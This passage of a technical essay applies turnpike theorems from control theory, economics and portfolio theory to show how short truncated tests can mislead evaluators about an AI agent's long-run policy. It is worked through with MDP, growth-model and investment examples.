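Lengthening the test doesn't improve its result until it reaches 21 steps. A 20-step test supports the wrong conclusion as strongly as a two-step test, and nothing in its record suggests that one more step would reverse the agent's choice. In the earlier example of steering a quantity towards 1, the first move gradually approached its long-run value as the horizon grew, because the planner could choose any speed. When an agent must choose between separate actions, its first move stays the same until a longer horizon makes another action better.

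A window test of the same agent is more informative. If the agent's planning horizon extends past the end of the test, its first action shows that it waits. Evaluators need to look at its actions rather than its reward, because it receives no reward during the next 19 steps and an agent that took the reward of 1 would score higher.

The long-run choice depends on the discount factor. Waiting is better only if $\gamma^{20}$ is greater than one tenth, which means that $\gamma$ must exceed about 0.891. In a 20-step truncated test, an agent with $\gamma = 0.89$ and an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ both take the 1, but only the second would wait if the test were long enough.

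### Discount factors at which the best policy changes

Making an agent more patient by raising its discount factor $\gamma$ can change its first move and then change it back, as the fork of Samiei and colleagues shows. In the endless problem, the right branch is worth $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$ and the left branch 10. An agent with a low discount factor goes left because it gives little weight to the gain of 50. Once $\gamma$ rises past about 0.276, the right branch is worth more and the agent goes right. Past about 0.724, the agent gives the later loss of 50 enough weight that it goes left again. An evaluator who sees an agent go left cannot tell whether it is very short-sighted or very far-sighted, and the two kinds of agent could behave quite differently elsewhere.

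*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a switch in the best policy can determine whether a robot ever reaches its goal. The robot moves along a line of six positions numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. Each step costs one more than the number of the robot's current position, so walking from 0 to the goal costs 15 in total. Staying at 0 by pushing against the wall costs 1 per step for ever. Without discounting, the total cost of staying is infinite, so the robot should walk. With a discount factor below about 0.916, staying at the wall is the cheapest policy. A robot that follows this policy will fail to reach the goal however long the test runs.

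With a discount factor of 0.95, the robot does walk to the goal in the endless problem. But in a test truncated to 20 steps or fewer, it would still stand at the wall, because standing there that long incurs a smaller total penalty than the journey. Such a test could not distinguish it from a robot that would never walk to the goal.

Near a discount factor at which the best policy changes, the action gap shrinks towards zero, and the sufficient horizon grows without limit. In many problems the turnpike integer does too. In Feinberg and He's simplest example, the agent chooses once between investing and borrowing. Investing costs 1 now and pays 1 at every later step. Borrowing pays 1 now and costs 1 at every later step. In the endless problem, investing is better when $\gamma$ exceeds 0.5. With $n$ steps it is better only if

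$$\gamma^n < 2\gamma - 1.$$

$N$ is then 6 for $\gamma = 0.51$, 9 for $\gamma = 0.501$ and 19 for $\gamma = 0.500001$. Any test length the evaluators choose is too short for some discount factor just above 0.5.

Lewis and Paul (2019), in *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, found that this happens in all but some exceptional problems. $N$ is finite at every fixed discount factor, but it approaches infinity near a "taboo set" of discount factors. They warn that when planners estimate a discount factor and then use it to decide how far to look ahead, a small error in the estimate may matter a great deal.

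The discount factors that should worry a tester are rare. Feinberg and He prove that each problem has only finitely many discount factors at which the set of optimal policies changes, and that $N$ stays bounded outside arbitrarily small intervals around those values and near 1. $N$ also grows slowly in the investment example, where coming ten times closer to 0.5 adds only three or four steps. The general bound suggests that the same narrowing around a switch at 0.99 would add about 229 steps. In the delayed-reward example, $N$ doesn't grow near the switch at 0.891. It is 1 just below the switch and 21 just above.

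A mistake near a switch also does little harm by the agent's own objective, because the two policies have almost the same value under it. This is less reassuring to an evaluator than to a planner choosing on their own behalf. Two suppliers may be nearly equal under a purchasing agent's objective but very different for the firm if one of them breaks labor law and the objective doesn't account for that.

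Evaluators may also have no reason to expect a particular discount factor, because developers often choose one that helps the agent learn well. Samiei and colleagues trained agents to collect 40 rewards on a grid, and the best-performing discount factor was 0.938 when the rewards lay in tight clusters and 0.969 when they were scattered. With $R = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, that change in discount factor alone raises the sufficient horizon from 91 steps to 206.

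One result by Feinberg and He bounds $N$ without using an action gap. If the discount factor is small enough, $N$ is at most the number of states. But the threshold their formula gives is never above one half in a problem where the choice of policy matters. At $\gamma = 0.5$, an agent weights a reward ten steps away about a thousandth as much as an immediate one, so the guarantee covers only agents that hardly plan ahead.

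For larger discount factors, the size of the problem gives no such bound. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Huang, 2013) shows that the number of passes value iteration needs to find an optimal policy can grow arbitrarily quickly with the size of the problem. A large $N$ can arise even with three states. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent chooses between a single reward now and a reward of 1 at every step from the next one onwards, which is worth 9. If the single reward is 8.99, the planner needs a horizon of 66 steps to choose the stream. Raising the single reward to 8.999999, with nothing else changed, increases the required horizon to 153 steps.

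### Planners that do not discount, and planners that dislike risk

The bound fails at $\gamma = 1$ because the rewards beyond the horizon no longer have a finite total value. Piunovskiy replaces it with a condition on how much one extra step of horizon adds to the value of each state. If the difference between the largest and smallest of these additions tends to zero as the horizon grows, there is a number $K$ such that the decisions in all but the last $K$ steps are *average optimal*, meaning that following them forever would earn the highest possible average reward per step.

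This guarantee is weaker than the discounted theorem's. A policy that wastes its first thousand steps and then behaves perfectly has the same long-run average as one that behaves perfectly throughout. If several policies are average optimal, the theorem does not establish which one the early moves will follow.

The condition on the values can also fail, and then the effect of the end may never disappear. In one instance of an example that Piunovskiy analyses, an agent has a stock of fuel and can keep moving until the stock drops below zero. The efficient move uses 2 units and earns a reward of 2. The other move earns 2.2 and uses either 2 or 3 units with equal probability, so it earns only 0.88 per unit on average. If the stock is very large and even, the optimal first move is the efficient one, but if the stock is odd, however large, the optimal first move is the inefficient one. This is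 because the efficient move never turns an odd stock into an even one, so an agent that relied on it would waste a unit at the end.

The advantage of the inefficient move is 0.2 when the stock is 3 and 0.1 when it is 5, and halves with every further two units. An exact optimiser therefore never settles on one opening move, but a planner with even a slight tolerance for error could choose either.

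Shapiro's theorem also assumes that the agent maximises an average. An agent that dislikes risk may maximise something else, and then even a plan with no end can have early moves that differ from its later ones. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, study agents that maximise

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\theta Z}\right],$$

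where $Z$ is the discounted total reward. For small $\theta$ this is roughly the average of $Z$ plus $\theta/2$ times its variance, so a negative $\theta$ makes the agent risk-averse. Such an agent may have no optimal stationary policy. Bäuerle and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, it always has an optimal policy that becomes stationary after a finite number of steps. They call the step at which this happens the turnpike, a third use of the word.

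This happens because discounting leaves less reward at stake in a bet on step 100 than in the same bet on step 1. When the stakes shrink, the agent's aversion to the risk shrinks faster than the stakes do. Suppose that at every step it can take a sure reward of 1 or toss a coin for 3 or nothing, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\theta = -1$. It prefers the coin once $0.99^t$ falls below about 0.481, where $t$ is the number of steps already taken, so it takes the sure reward on the first 73 steps and tosses the coin on every step after that.

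In a 50-step window test, this agent would never gamble. Its early behavior is a poor guide to its long-run policy, even though it has no final date, plans perfectly and faces the same choice at every step. If it were ten times as risk-averse, it would switch to its long-run policy 229 steps later. Bäuerle and colleagues note that with infinitely many states, an agent may never switch to a stationary policy.

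### Why the test alone cannot reveal the turnpike integer

All the bounds above use facts that a short test does not supply, such as the largest possible reward or the size of the action gap. A simple construction shows that, without further assumptions, observing a truncated test cannot reveal these facts, however long the test is.

Suppose evaluators run a truncated test of $m$ steps. From the starting state, the agent can either take a reward of 1, after which nothing more happens, or enter a corridor that gives no reward for $m$ steps. Compare two reward functions, one in which the room at the end of the corridor is empty and one in which it holds a single reward of $2/\gamma^m$. The agent cannot collect anything from that room during the test, so every reward that counts is the same under both functions. The agent therefore computes the same values and makes the same moves under both,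 taking the reward of 1 each time.

Without a final date, the agent takes the 1 if the room is empty. If the room holds the reward, entering the corridor is worth 2 today, so the agent goes in. The turnpike integer is 1 if the room is empty and $m+1$ if it holds the reward. The test records are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can distinguish the two. A longer test has the same problem, because one can build the same pair of reward functions with a longer corridor.

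The hidden reward can be realistic in size when $\gamma$ is close to 1. For $m = 50$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it needs to be only about 3.3 times the reward that the evaluators can see, compared with 388 times at $\gamma = 0.9$. Delayed rewards of about 3.3 times are common in business, where a supplier may pay a loyalty rebate at the end of the year or a customer may renew a contract after a trial.

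The objection does show what kind of outside knowledge would help. If evaluators know $\gamma$ and a limit $R$ on the size of any reward, they know that everything after step $m$ can change the value of each first action by at most $\gamma^m R/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\Delta_m$ be the margin by which the best first action beats the next best in the $m$-step problem. If

$$\Delta_m > \frac{2\gamma^m R}{1-\gamma},$$

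then no reward beyond the test can overturn the choice, and the agent's first move is the long-run one. In the example of one now or ten later, a 20-step test gives a margin of 1 for taking the reward at once. The inequality requires a margin of more than 24.3, so the evaluators would know that they cannot yet draw a conclusion. They would need 65 steps, at which point the margin is only 0.22 but the possible influence of later rewards is smaller still.

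To use this check, evaluators need the agent's values, not just its actions. Watching an agent take the 1 shows which action it prefers, but not by how much. With a language-model agent, evaluators may have neither a trustworthy $\gamma$ nor a list of what the agent counts as a reward.

A window test would distinguish the two rooms, because the agent's objective extends past the test and its first move shows whether it enters the corridor. But the test can't distinguish some other pairs of reward functions. Suppose the corridor ends in a fork with branches worth 10 and 5, and two reward functions differ only in which branch is worth 10. If reaching the fork is worth the walk, the agent enters the corridor and makes the same first $m$ moves under both reward functions, but it takes opposite branches at the fork.

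A late-start test would settle that question in one step by placing the agent at the fork, provided the evaluators already know the fork exists.

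## How discounting and diminishing returns set the speed of approach

Impatience makes an agent's opening moves easier to predict from a truncated test, because the first move usually stops changing at a shorter horizon. This holds whether the agent chooses among separate actions or steers a quantity gradually. When the agent steers a quantity gradually, impatience can also slow its approach to the steady state.

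### The same target with less patience

Take again the planner who moves a quantity $x$ from 0 towards 1 and pays for speed. With discounting, it minimises

$$\int_0^T e^{-\rho t}\left[(x-1)^2+u^2\right]dt, \qquad \dot x = u.$$

Continuous-time models use a *discount rate* $\rho$ in place of a discount factor. Each unit of delay multiplies a cost's weight by $e^{-\rho}$, so $\rho = 0$ means no discounting and $\rho = 1$ corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.37.

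Every optimal path now satisfies $\ddot x = \rho\dot x + x - 1$. The solutions have the form $1 + Ae^{r_1t} + Be^{r_2t}$, with roots

$$r_{1,2} = \frac{\rho \pm \sqrt{\rho^2+4}}{2}.$$

The roots are −1 and 1 at $\rho = 0$, and −0.62 and 1.62 at $\rho = 1$. The steady state remains at 1 because staying there incurs no loss, no matter how the planner weights the future.

The negative root sets the speed of approach. With no end date, the planner's policy is $u = 1-x$ at $\rho = 0$ and $u = 0.62\,(1-x)$ at $\rho = 1$. The impatient planner ($\rho = 1$) moves more slowly because the penalty for speed comes now and the benefit of being near the target comes later. It covers 95% of the distance in 4.8 units of time, compared with 3.0 for the patient planner ($\rho = 0$).

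The positive root determines how quickly the influence of the endpoint fades with distance from the end. With a horizon of 10, requiring the planner to finish at 2 instead of 0 changes the first move by 0.0002 when $\rho = 0$ and by 0.0000004 when $\rho = 1$.

Trélat and Zuazua credit two earlier papers with showing that a long optimal path is approximately two endless plans joined together, one for the start and one for the end. If the undiscounted planner has to return to 0, the two pieces are mirror images. Discounting slows the first piece and speeds up the second, so the path rises more slowly than it falls.

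In a truncated test with zero terminal value, the planner may finish anywhere. The results are then:

| Test length | First move as a share of its long-run value, $\rho=0$ | Same, $\rho=1$ | Final position, $\rho=0$ | Same, $\rho=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 86% | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 96% | 98% | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 99.98% | 0.96 | 0.88 |

A truncated test is a more accurate guide to the first move for the impatient agent than for the patient one, but a less accurate guide to where the agent ends up. The impatient agent's first move is within 5% of its long-run value in a test of 1.5 units, but the test must last 5.4 units before its final position is within 5% of the steady state. For the patient agent, the figures are 1.8 and 3.7 units. The difference in first-move accuracy is larger if the planner has to return to 0, because the end then forces a bigger change of course.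 With that requirement, the first move in a test of length 2 reaches 90% of its long-run value at $\rho = 1$ and 76% at $\rho = 0$.

Slow movement alone is not evidence of impatience. When there is no end date, a planner that does not discount but has a speed penalty of $2.62u^2$ instead of $u^2$ also follows the policy $u = 0.62\,(1-x)$. No window test can distinguish the two planners in that case, however long it runs. A truncated test of length 1 can, because the impatient planner starts at a speed of 0.53 and the patient one at 0.34. The patient planner starts more slowly because it gives more weight to the later benefits that the end of the test removes.

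### Saving when returns diminish

In the standard growth model that economists built on Ramsey's work, the speed of approach also depends on how quickly the returns to capital diminish. Let $k$ be an economy's capital per worker and $f(k)$ its output. A fraction $\delta$ of the capital wears out each year, and people consume $c$, so

$$\dot k = f(k) - \delta k - c.$$

The planner maximises the discounted total of a utility $c^{1-\theta}/(1-\theta)$, or $\ln c$ when $\theta = 1$. The *relative risk aversion* $\theta$ measures how quickly the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as consumption rises proportionally. If consumption doubles, one more unit is worth half as much as before at $\theta = 1$ and a sixteenth as much at $\theta = 4$. The model contains no risk, but a high $\theta$ still makes the planner reluctant to accept low consumption now in return for high consumption later.

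Along an optimal path, consumption grows at the rate

$$\frac{\dot c}{c} = \frac{f'(k)-\delta-\rho}{\theta}.$$

Growth stops when $f'(k) = \rho + \delta$, which means that an extra unit of capital yields just enough to cover its wear and the planner's impatience. This condition fixes the steady state. Close to it, the gap in capital changes at the rate

$$r = \frac{\rho - \sqrt{\rho^2 - 4f''(k)\,c/\theta}}{2}.$$

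The formula has the same form as the negative root in the quadratic example, with $-4f''(k)c/\theta$ in place of 4. Diminishing returns make $f''(k)$ negative, so $r$ is negative and the gap closes.

Suppose that a third of income goes to capital, so that $f(k) = Ak^{1/3}$, and that $\delta = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.03$ a year. At the steady state, $f'(k)$ is 0.08, annual output is 24% of the capital stock and annual consumption is 19% of it. With $\theta = 1$, $r$ is −0.087, so half the gap closes in about 8 years. With $\theta = 4$, $r$ is −0.038, and closing half the gap takes about 18.5 years.

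Raising the capital share to two thirds makes returns diminish much more gently, which lengthens the half-lives to about 23 and 61 years. When returns diminish steeply, an economy short of capital earns far more on the next unit than it would at the steady state, so it has a strong reason to build up capital quickly. This extra return is smaller when returns diminish gently, so the economy loses little by waiting.

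The steady-state condition does not contain $\theta$, so planners who differ only in $\theta$ approach the same steady state. Suppose the capital share is again one third and each planner starts with 10% less capital than in the steady state. The planner with $\theta = 1$ at first consumes about 6.1% less than its steady-state level, and the planner with $\theta = 4$ about 3.6% less. After 18.5 years, the first economy is 2% short of its steady-state capital and the second is 5% short, so a ten-year test would end with both still approaching it.

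The influence of a final date fades faster than the gap in capital closes. Near the steady state, that influence halves with every 5.9 years of distance from the end when $\theta = 1$, and with every 10.3 years when $\theta = 4$. So as the horizon lengthens, the first moves again stop changing before the horizon is long enough for capital to reach the steady state.

### Patience also changes the destination

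The discount rate $\rho$ appears in the condition $f'(k) = \rho+\delta$, so planners who differ only in patience accumulate different amounts of capital. Lowering $\rho$ from 0.03 to 0.01 raises steady-state capital by 54% and consumption by 5%.

Suppose both planners have $\theta = 1$ and start from the less patient planner's steady state. The less patient planner keeps capital constant, while the more patient one increases it by a little over 3% in the first year and eventually by 54%. A test with a one-year window would record this small difference, and evaluators would need a model of production to predict how large it will become.

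Because the destination moves, impatience can even speed up the approach:

| Discount rate $\rho$ | Steady-state capital ($\rho=0.03$ is 100) | Years for half the gap to close | Years for the influence of the end to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 154 | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.03 | 100 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| 0.10 | 39 | 4.4 | 2.7 |

Raising $\rho$ from 0.03 to 0.10 shortens the half-life because the more impatient planner settles at a lower capital stock, where returns diminish more steeply. If $f''(k)c$ had stayed the same, the half-life would have lengthened from 8.0 to 11.1 years, as the quadratic example suggests.

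A growth model in Grüne, Kellett and Weller (2017), in *On the relation between turnpike properties for finite and infinite horizon optimal control problems*, has a speed of approach that does not depend on patience at all. Output is $Ak^\alpha$, utility is logarithmic, and production uses up all the capital in each period. The optimal policy without an end date is to invest a fixed share of output, equal to $\alpha$ times the discount factor $\gamma$:

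$$k_{t+1} = \alpha\gamma A k_t^{\alpha}.$$

On a logarithmic scale, the distance to the steady state is multiplied by $\alpha$ each period, whatever $\gamma$ is. If $\alpha$ is one third, a planner with $\gamma = 0.9$ invests 30% of output and one with $\gamma = 0.5$ invests 16.7%. They approach their steady states at the same rate, but the impatient planner ends up with 41% as much capital.

In this model a single move reveals the agent's patience. An evaluator who knows $\alpha$ and sees an endless planner invest 30% of output can divide one by the other to find $\gamma$. In a truncated test the same calculation gives too low a figure. Working backwards from a last period in which the planner consumes everything, the share it invests with $n$ periods left is

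$$a\,\frac{1-a^{n-1}}{1-a^{n}}, \qquad a = \alpha\gamma.$$

With two periods left, the planner with $\gamma = 0.9$ invests 23.1%, and the evaluator would estimate $\gamma$ at 0.69. The planner with $\gamma = 0.5$ invests 14.3%, which gives an estimate of 0.43. The patient planner's first investment rate is 77% of its long-run rate, and the impatient planner's is 86%.

In all three models, impatience weakens the effect of the end of the horizon on the first move. It slows the approach to the steady state only in the quadratic example, where it leaves the steady state itself unchanged. An evaluator who knows that an agent is impatient can therefore trust the first move of a truncated test more, but cannot tell from impatience alone whether the agent will settle slowly.

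### Conditions under which discounted plans settle

With one kind of capital and returns that diminish throughout, as here, optimal plans without an end date converge at any positive discount rate. Convergence needs further conditions when there are several kinds of capital. Brock and Scheinkman's *Global asymptotic stability of optimal control systems* and Cass and Shell's *The structure and stability of competitive dynamical systems*, both from 1976, give such conditions.

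The main idea can be stated with shadow prices. Let $q$ be the list of shadow prices and $k$ the list of capital stocks, with stars for their steady-state values. Consider the quantity

$$W = (q-q^*)\cdot(k-k^*).$$

In problems with diminishing returns, $W$ cannot be positive along an optimal path, because an extra unit of capital is worth more when capital is scarce. The rate of change of $W$ is the sum of terms from the curvature of utility and production, which are never negative, and the discounting term $\rho W$, which is never positive. Without discounting, only the curvature terms remain, so $W$ never falls.

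Cass and Shell's condition requires that, for every distance $\varepsilon$, $W$ rises at a rate of at least some $\eta > 0$ whenever capital is farther than $\varepsilon$ from the steady state. Since $W$ starts at some value $W_0$ and can't exceed zero, the path can spend at most $|W_0|/\eta$ units of time farther than $\varepsilon$ away. Strict dissipativity gives a similar bound. Brock and Scheinkman give a condition on the curvature itself that ensures the curvature terms outweigh the discounting term.

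In the quadratic example, this condition holds for every $\rho$ below 2. It is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, so an agent that fails it may still converge. The planner in the example also converges at higher discount rates, though at $\rho = 3$ it does so slowly, because the negative root is −0.30.

Kolokoltsov and Yang divide the discounted theorems into two classes. In an *asymptotic* theorem, there is a threshold below 1 such that the optimal path converges to the steady state for every discount factor above it. A *neighbourhood* theorem, the version associated with the economist Lionel McKenzie, guarantees only that the path eventually stays within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the steady state. The threshold depends on $\varepsilon$, and a smaller neighbourhood requires a discount factor closer to 1. Under a neighbourhood theorem, an agent could keep moving near the steady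 state for ever.

Few of these theorems give a usable figure for the threshold. Kolokoltsov and Yang describe one by Luigi Montrucchio that does, for paths that start near the steady state. His threshold is one minus the ratio of the least curvature of the one-period reward to the greatest curvature of the value of the whole plan. If the ratio is 0.1, discount factors above 0.9 are high enough. The agent needs less patience when the reward falls off more sharply around the best choice.

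Grüne and Krügel (2021), in *Local turnpike analysis using local dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control*, replace curvature with a comparison of costs. They start from a discounted form of strict dissipativity, which makes it possible to count each step's excess cost over the steady state after allowing for stored energy. Let $C$ be a number such that, from any state, the total excess cost of the best plan is at most $C$ times the smallest excess cost of a single step there. The plan has a turnpike if

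$$C < \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The right side is the agent's average lifespan, in steps, if we replace its discounting with the equivalent random end date. If the planner can cut the excess cost by 10% at every step, starting from its smallest value, then $C = 10$ works and any $\gamma$ above 0.9 is enough. If it can cut the excess by only 1% a step, $\gamma$ must be above 0.99 for the same guarantee. An agent that needs longer to reach the steady state must therefore be more patient for the theorem to guarantee that it goes there. With heavier discounting than the theorems allow, optimal plans may cycle, or their destination may depend on where they start.

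### Late mistakes that discounting hides

Discounting weakens the guarantee in another way for agents that are only nearly optimal. Without discounting, a plan that falls $\delta$ short of the best total can spend only a limited time away from the turnpike. Discounting means that a large departure late in the plan barely changes the total, so Grüne and colleagues limit their definition to the first $M$ steps. The loss allowed under that definition may have to shrink towards zero as $M$ grows.

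Grüne and Krügel's proof shows how fast the guarantee weakens over time. If a plan is within $\delta$ of the best total at the start, the part that remains at step $t$ is guaranteed only to be within $\delta/\gamma^t$ of the best continuation from there. For $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the permitted loss at step 100 is about 1.7, which is 169 times $\delta$. An agent can therefore come very close to maximizing its discounted objective and still behave badly a hundred steps later. A high discounted score in a long test is weak evidence about the late steps, so evaluators would need to inspect those steps directly.

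### When finite and endless plans share a turnpike

A truncated test observes a finite plan, but the deployed agent may have no end date. Grüne and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the finite problem has a turnpike if and only if the endless one does. Discounted problems must meet two conditions. First, as the horizon grows, the best finite-horizon total must approach the best endless total, at a rate that holds across each bounded region of starting states. Second, the part of a good plan that remains after many steps must contribute little to the discounted total. Both conditions hold if, for example, costs are bounded.

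If nearly optimal endless plans spend most of their first $M$ steps near the steady state, so do nearly optimal plans for a long finite problem. Discounting makes anything after the finite plan's last step contribute little, so the plan followed by a good continuation is nearly optimal for the endless problem. The converse also holds, because a nearly optimal endless plan cut off after a long time is nearly optimal for the finite problem.

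Grüne and colleagues' equivalence holds for every discount factor between 0 and 1, so a planner who has established a turnpike for one kind of problem can carry it over to the other. The equivalence doesn't establish that either problem has a turnpike, and they write that all the sufficient conditions they knew of for discounted problems work only when the discount factor is close enough to 1.

They also prove a version without discounting. It requires that, after subtracting a constant amount for each step, the best total stays within fixed limits as the horizon grows. The problem of the owner who reinvests everything until the last unit of time does not meet this requirement, because the best total consumption grows exponentially with the horizon, so the equivalence does not cover it.

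Evaluators need to infer an agent's endless plans from its finite ones, but a few test runs are not enough to justify that inference. The finite turnpike must hold for all long enough horizons and all starting states in a region, with the same limit on time away from the steady state in every case. Even then, the result applies only to agents with the same discount factor, and a change in patience between test and deployment can move the steady state.

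## Why only the far end of the utility function matters to a long-horizon investor

The growth models above gave the planner the same relative risk aversion at every level of consumption. Real preferences are rarely so uniform. An investor may be very cautious when poor and much bolder when rich. *Portfolio turnpike* theorems show that if the market keeps growing and the horizon is long, this investor's initial choices are almost the same as those of someone with constant relative risk aversion, equal to the value that the investor's own risk aversion approaches at very high wealth.

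In the simplest model, the investor starts with wealth $W$ and cares only about wealth at a final date $T$. A safe asset grows at the interest rate $r$. A risky asset has expected return $\mu$ and volatility $\sigma$, and the investor can move money between the two at any time. With constant relative risk aversion $\theta$, the best plan keeps the same fraction of wealth in the risky asset throughout:

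$$\pi = \frac{\mu - r}{\theta\sigma^2}.$$

If the risky asset returns 4 percentage points more than the safe one, with a volatility of 20%, an investor with $\theta = 2$ holds half their wealth in it. This fraction is the turnpike. The theorems are about policies rather than paths because wealth itself never settles.

### From one family of utilities to a general condition

Mossin (1968), in *Optimal multiperiod portfolio policies*, proved the first such result for utilities $U$ whose risk tolerance, $-U'(x)/U''(x)$, is a straight-line function of wealth $x$. He thought it reasonable to expect the result to hold for other utilities, but wrote that the generalization "does not appear easy to make". Hayne Leland extended the result to larger classes of utilities in 1972 and coined the term "portfolio turnpike", according to *Abstract, classic, and explicit turnpikes* by Guasoni, Kardaras and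 colleagues (2014).

Huberman and Ross (1983), in *Portfolio Turnpike Theorems, Risk Aversion, and Regularly Varying Utility Functions*, showed that the investor's policy converges as the horizon grows only if relative risk aversion, $-xU''(x)/U'(x)$, converges as wealth grows. They proved the converse only for some utilities. *Turnpike behavior of long-term investments* (Huang and Zariphopoulou, 1999) describes these as utilities that are bounded below and whose relative risk aversion tends to a number between 0 and 1, which excludes the investor with $\theta = 2$. Huang and Zariphopoulou's own sufficient condition is that the marginal utility $U'(x)$ becomes proportional to $x^{-\theta}$ at high wealth. They still knew of no necessary and sufficient condition that included all the earlier ones as special cases.

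When the interest rate is positive, a payoff that can never exceed some fixed amount costs very little today if it arrives far enough in the future. At 3% interest, a guaranteed $1 million in a hundred years costs about $50,000. A long-horizon investor can therefore pay for all modest outcomes with a small part of the budget. The investor spends the rest on a chance of very large outcomes, and how to invest it depends on the investor's utility at very high wealth. Huang and Zariphopoulou credit John Cox and Chi-fu Huang with the clearest statement of this argument.

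### An investor who must not end below a floor

Suppose an investor's final wealth $x$ must be at least $b$, and the investor has constant relative risk aversion $\theta$ over the surplus $x-b$, so that utility is $(x-b)^{1-\theta}/(1-\theta)$. Relative risk aversion over total wealth is then $\theta x/(x-b)$. With $\theta = 2$, it is 4 when wealth is twice $b$ and about 2.1 when wealth is twenty times $b$.

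To guarantee the floor, the investor needs $b\,e^{-rT}$ in the safe asset today. Any plan that is certain to end with at least $b$ is equivalent to holding this reserve and investing the remaining $W - b\,e^{-rT}$ in some way that never loses more than the whole remainder. What the remainder is worth at time $T$ is exactly the surplus over $b$. So the investor faces the standard problem with a smaller sum of money, and puts a fraction $\pi$ of that sum in the risky asset. As a share of total wealth, the risky holding is

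$$\pi\left(1 - \frac{b\,e^{-rT}}{W}\right).$$

*Optimal life-cycle consumption and investment decisions under age-dependent risk preferences* (2019) proves that a rule of this form is optimal, and *On the optimal design of a new class of proportional portfolio insurance* (2024) derives such a rule by the same switch from total wealth to surplus.

If the floor is half of present wealth and $r$ is 3%, the investor holds 51% of $\pi$ when the horizon is one year, 80% when it is thirty years and 97.5% when it is a hundred. The floor is the same in all three cases, but the reserve needed to secure it shrinks from 49% of wealth to 2.5%.

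These are the choices at the start, but later the formula uses current wealth and the time left in place of $W$ and $T$, so the floor's influence near the end depends on luck. The risky share is 88% of $\pi$ if the investor's wealth has quadrupled with one year to go, but only 28% of $\pi$ if it has fallen by 40% with five years to go.

### What a short test would measure

Suppose an AI agent manages a firm's cash reserve, and evaluators want to know how much risk it will take over decades. They run a one-year truncated test. With $\theta = 2$, a floor at half the reserve and the returns assumed above, the agent puts 25.7% in the risky asset. An agent with no floor and a relative risk aversion of 3.9 would do the same. With a hundred-year horizon, the agent with the floor would put 48.8% in the risky asset, while the agent without one would still put in 25.7%.

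The short test measures caution about small stakes and floors, but the long-run choice depends on the agent's attitude to very large outcomes, which the test doesn't include. A window test would distinguish the two agents at once, because an agent already planning for a hundred years holds 48.8% on the first day. But it would reveal almost nothing about the floor, which could dominate the agent's choices decades later after heavy losses.

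Evaluators could also tell the agents apart by testing them with larger sums. The risky share depends on the horizon and on wealth only through $b\,e^{-rT}/W$, so multiplying wealth by 19.5 in a one-year test has the same effect as extending the horizon to a hundred years. This works only if the agent treats the larger sum as real and the floor stays at the same amount of money.

An objective that combines several goals can make a short test misleading in the same way. Guasoni, Kardaras and colleagues consider a retirement fund whose manager maximizes a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. At long horizons, the manager invests for the least risk-averse member, whatever positive weights the others have. Suppose two members have relative risk aversions of 2 and 4, and the more cautious member has 100 times the other's weight. If we set present wealth at 1, the combined risk aversion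 is 3.98 at that level. It falls to 3 at ten times present wealth and to 2.02 at a hundred times. In a very short truncated test, the manager would seem to serve the cautious member almost exclusively.

The far end of the utility function can also make an agent more cautious over a long horizon than evaluators would expect from a short test. *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment Model with General Utility Functions* (Bian and Zheng, 2014) solves the problem of an investor who values every dollar equally up to a ceiling and gains nothing beyond it. Suppose the ceiling is twice present wealth and the market is the one above. With one year to go, the paper's formula implies that the investor borrows to put 387% of wealth into the risky asset, with a 41% chance of ending with nothing. With 24 years to go, the safe asset alone will reach the ceiling, so the investor takes no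 risk.

### Bonuses that fade as the horizon grows

Guasoni, Muhle-Karbe and Xing (2013), in *Robust Portfolios and Weak Incentives in Long-Run Investments*, apply this to executive pay. They model a manager with constant relative risk aversion who receives cash, a share of the firm and call options that pay only if the firm's value ends above a fixed exercise price. Shareholders grant the options to encourage risk-taking, and near the exercise price the options give the manager a reason to gamble. Far above it, each extra dollar of firm value brings the manager a constant number of cents, so relative risk aversion there returns to what it was before the grant.

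The *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed final value that the manager would accept in place of a risky plan, measures how much the options matter. If the manager invests for the whole period as if the options did not exist, the certainty equivalent is lower than under the best plan, but the fraction lost tends to zero as the horizon grows. The turnpike theorems compare only the early part of two plans, which could still diverge later with bad results. This theorem covers the entire period, provided that the safe asset grows without limit and the manager is not too risk-averse at low values.

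The manager can neither sell nor hedge the grant, so its value to the manager depends on personal risk aversion. A longer-dated option therefore need not be a stronger incentive, even though it is worth more on the market. However, the theorem describes a limit, and real grants may be far from it. Guasoni and colleagues put the typical vesting period at ten years, and at 3% interest the present cost of a fixed sum falls by only 26% in that time.

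For the agent that manages the cash reserve, the counterpart would be a bonus that its designers add to its objective, such as a fixed reward if the reserve ends at least 20% above its starting value. In a one-year test, the safe asset earns only 3%, so the agent has to take risks to reach the threshold, and the bonus may change its behavior a great deal. Over a hundred years, the agent can secure the bonus by keeping about 6% of the reserve in the safe asset, so it has little reason to change what it does with the rest. A fixed penalty for ending below the threshold would also matter less over a long horizon. Designers who tuned either one on truncated tests could overestimate its effect in a long deployment.

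The argument does not cover every addition to an objective:

- A reward that keeps changing the agent's attitude at ever higher outcomes does not fade. Guasoni and colleagues show that options with many exercise prices, extending without limit, can turn a payoff $x$ into $x^\alpha$. This changes relative risk aversion from $\theta$ to $\alpha\theta + 1 - \alpha$ at every level of wealth. The effect lasts, but it may go the wrong way: squaring the payoff of a manager with $\theta = 3$ raises risk aversion to 5.
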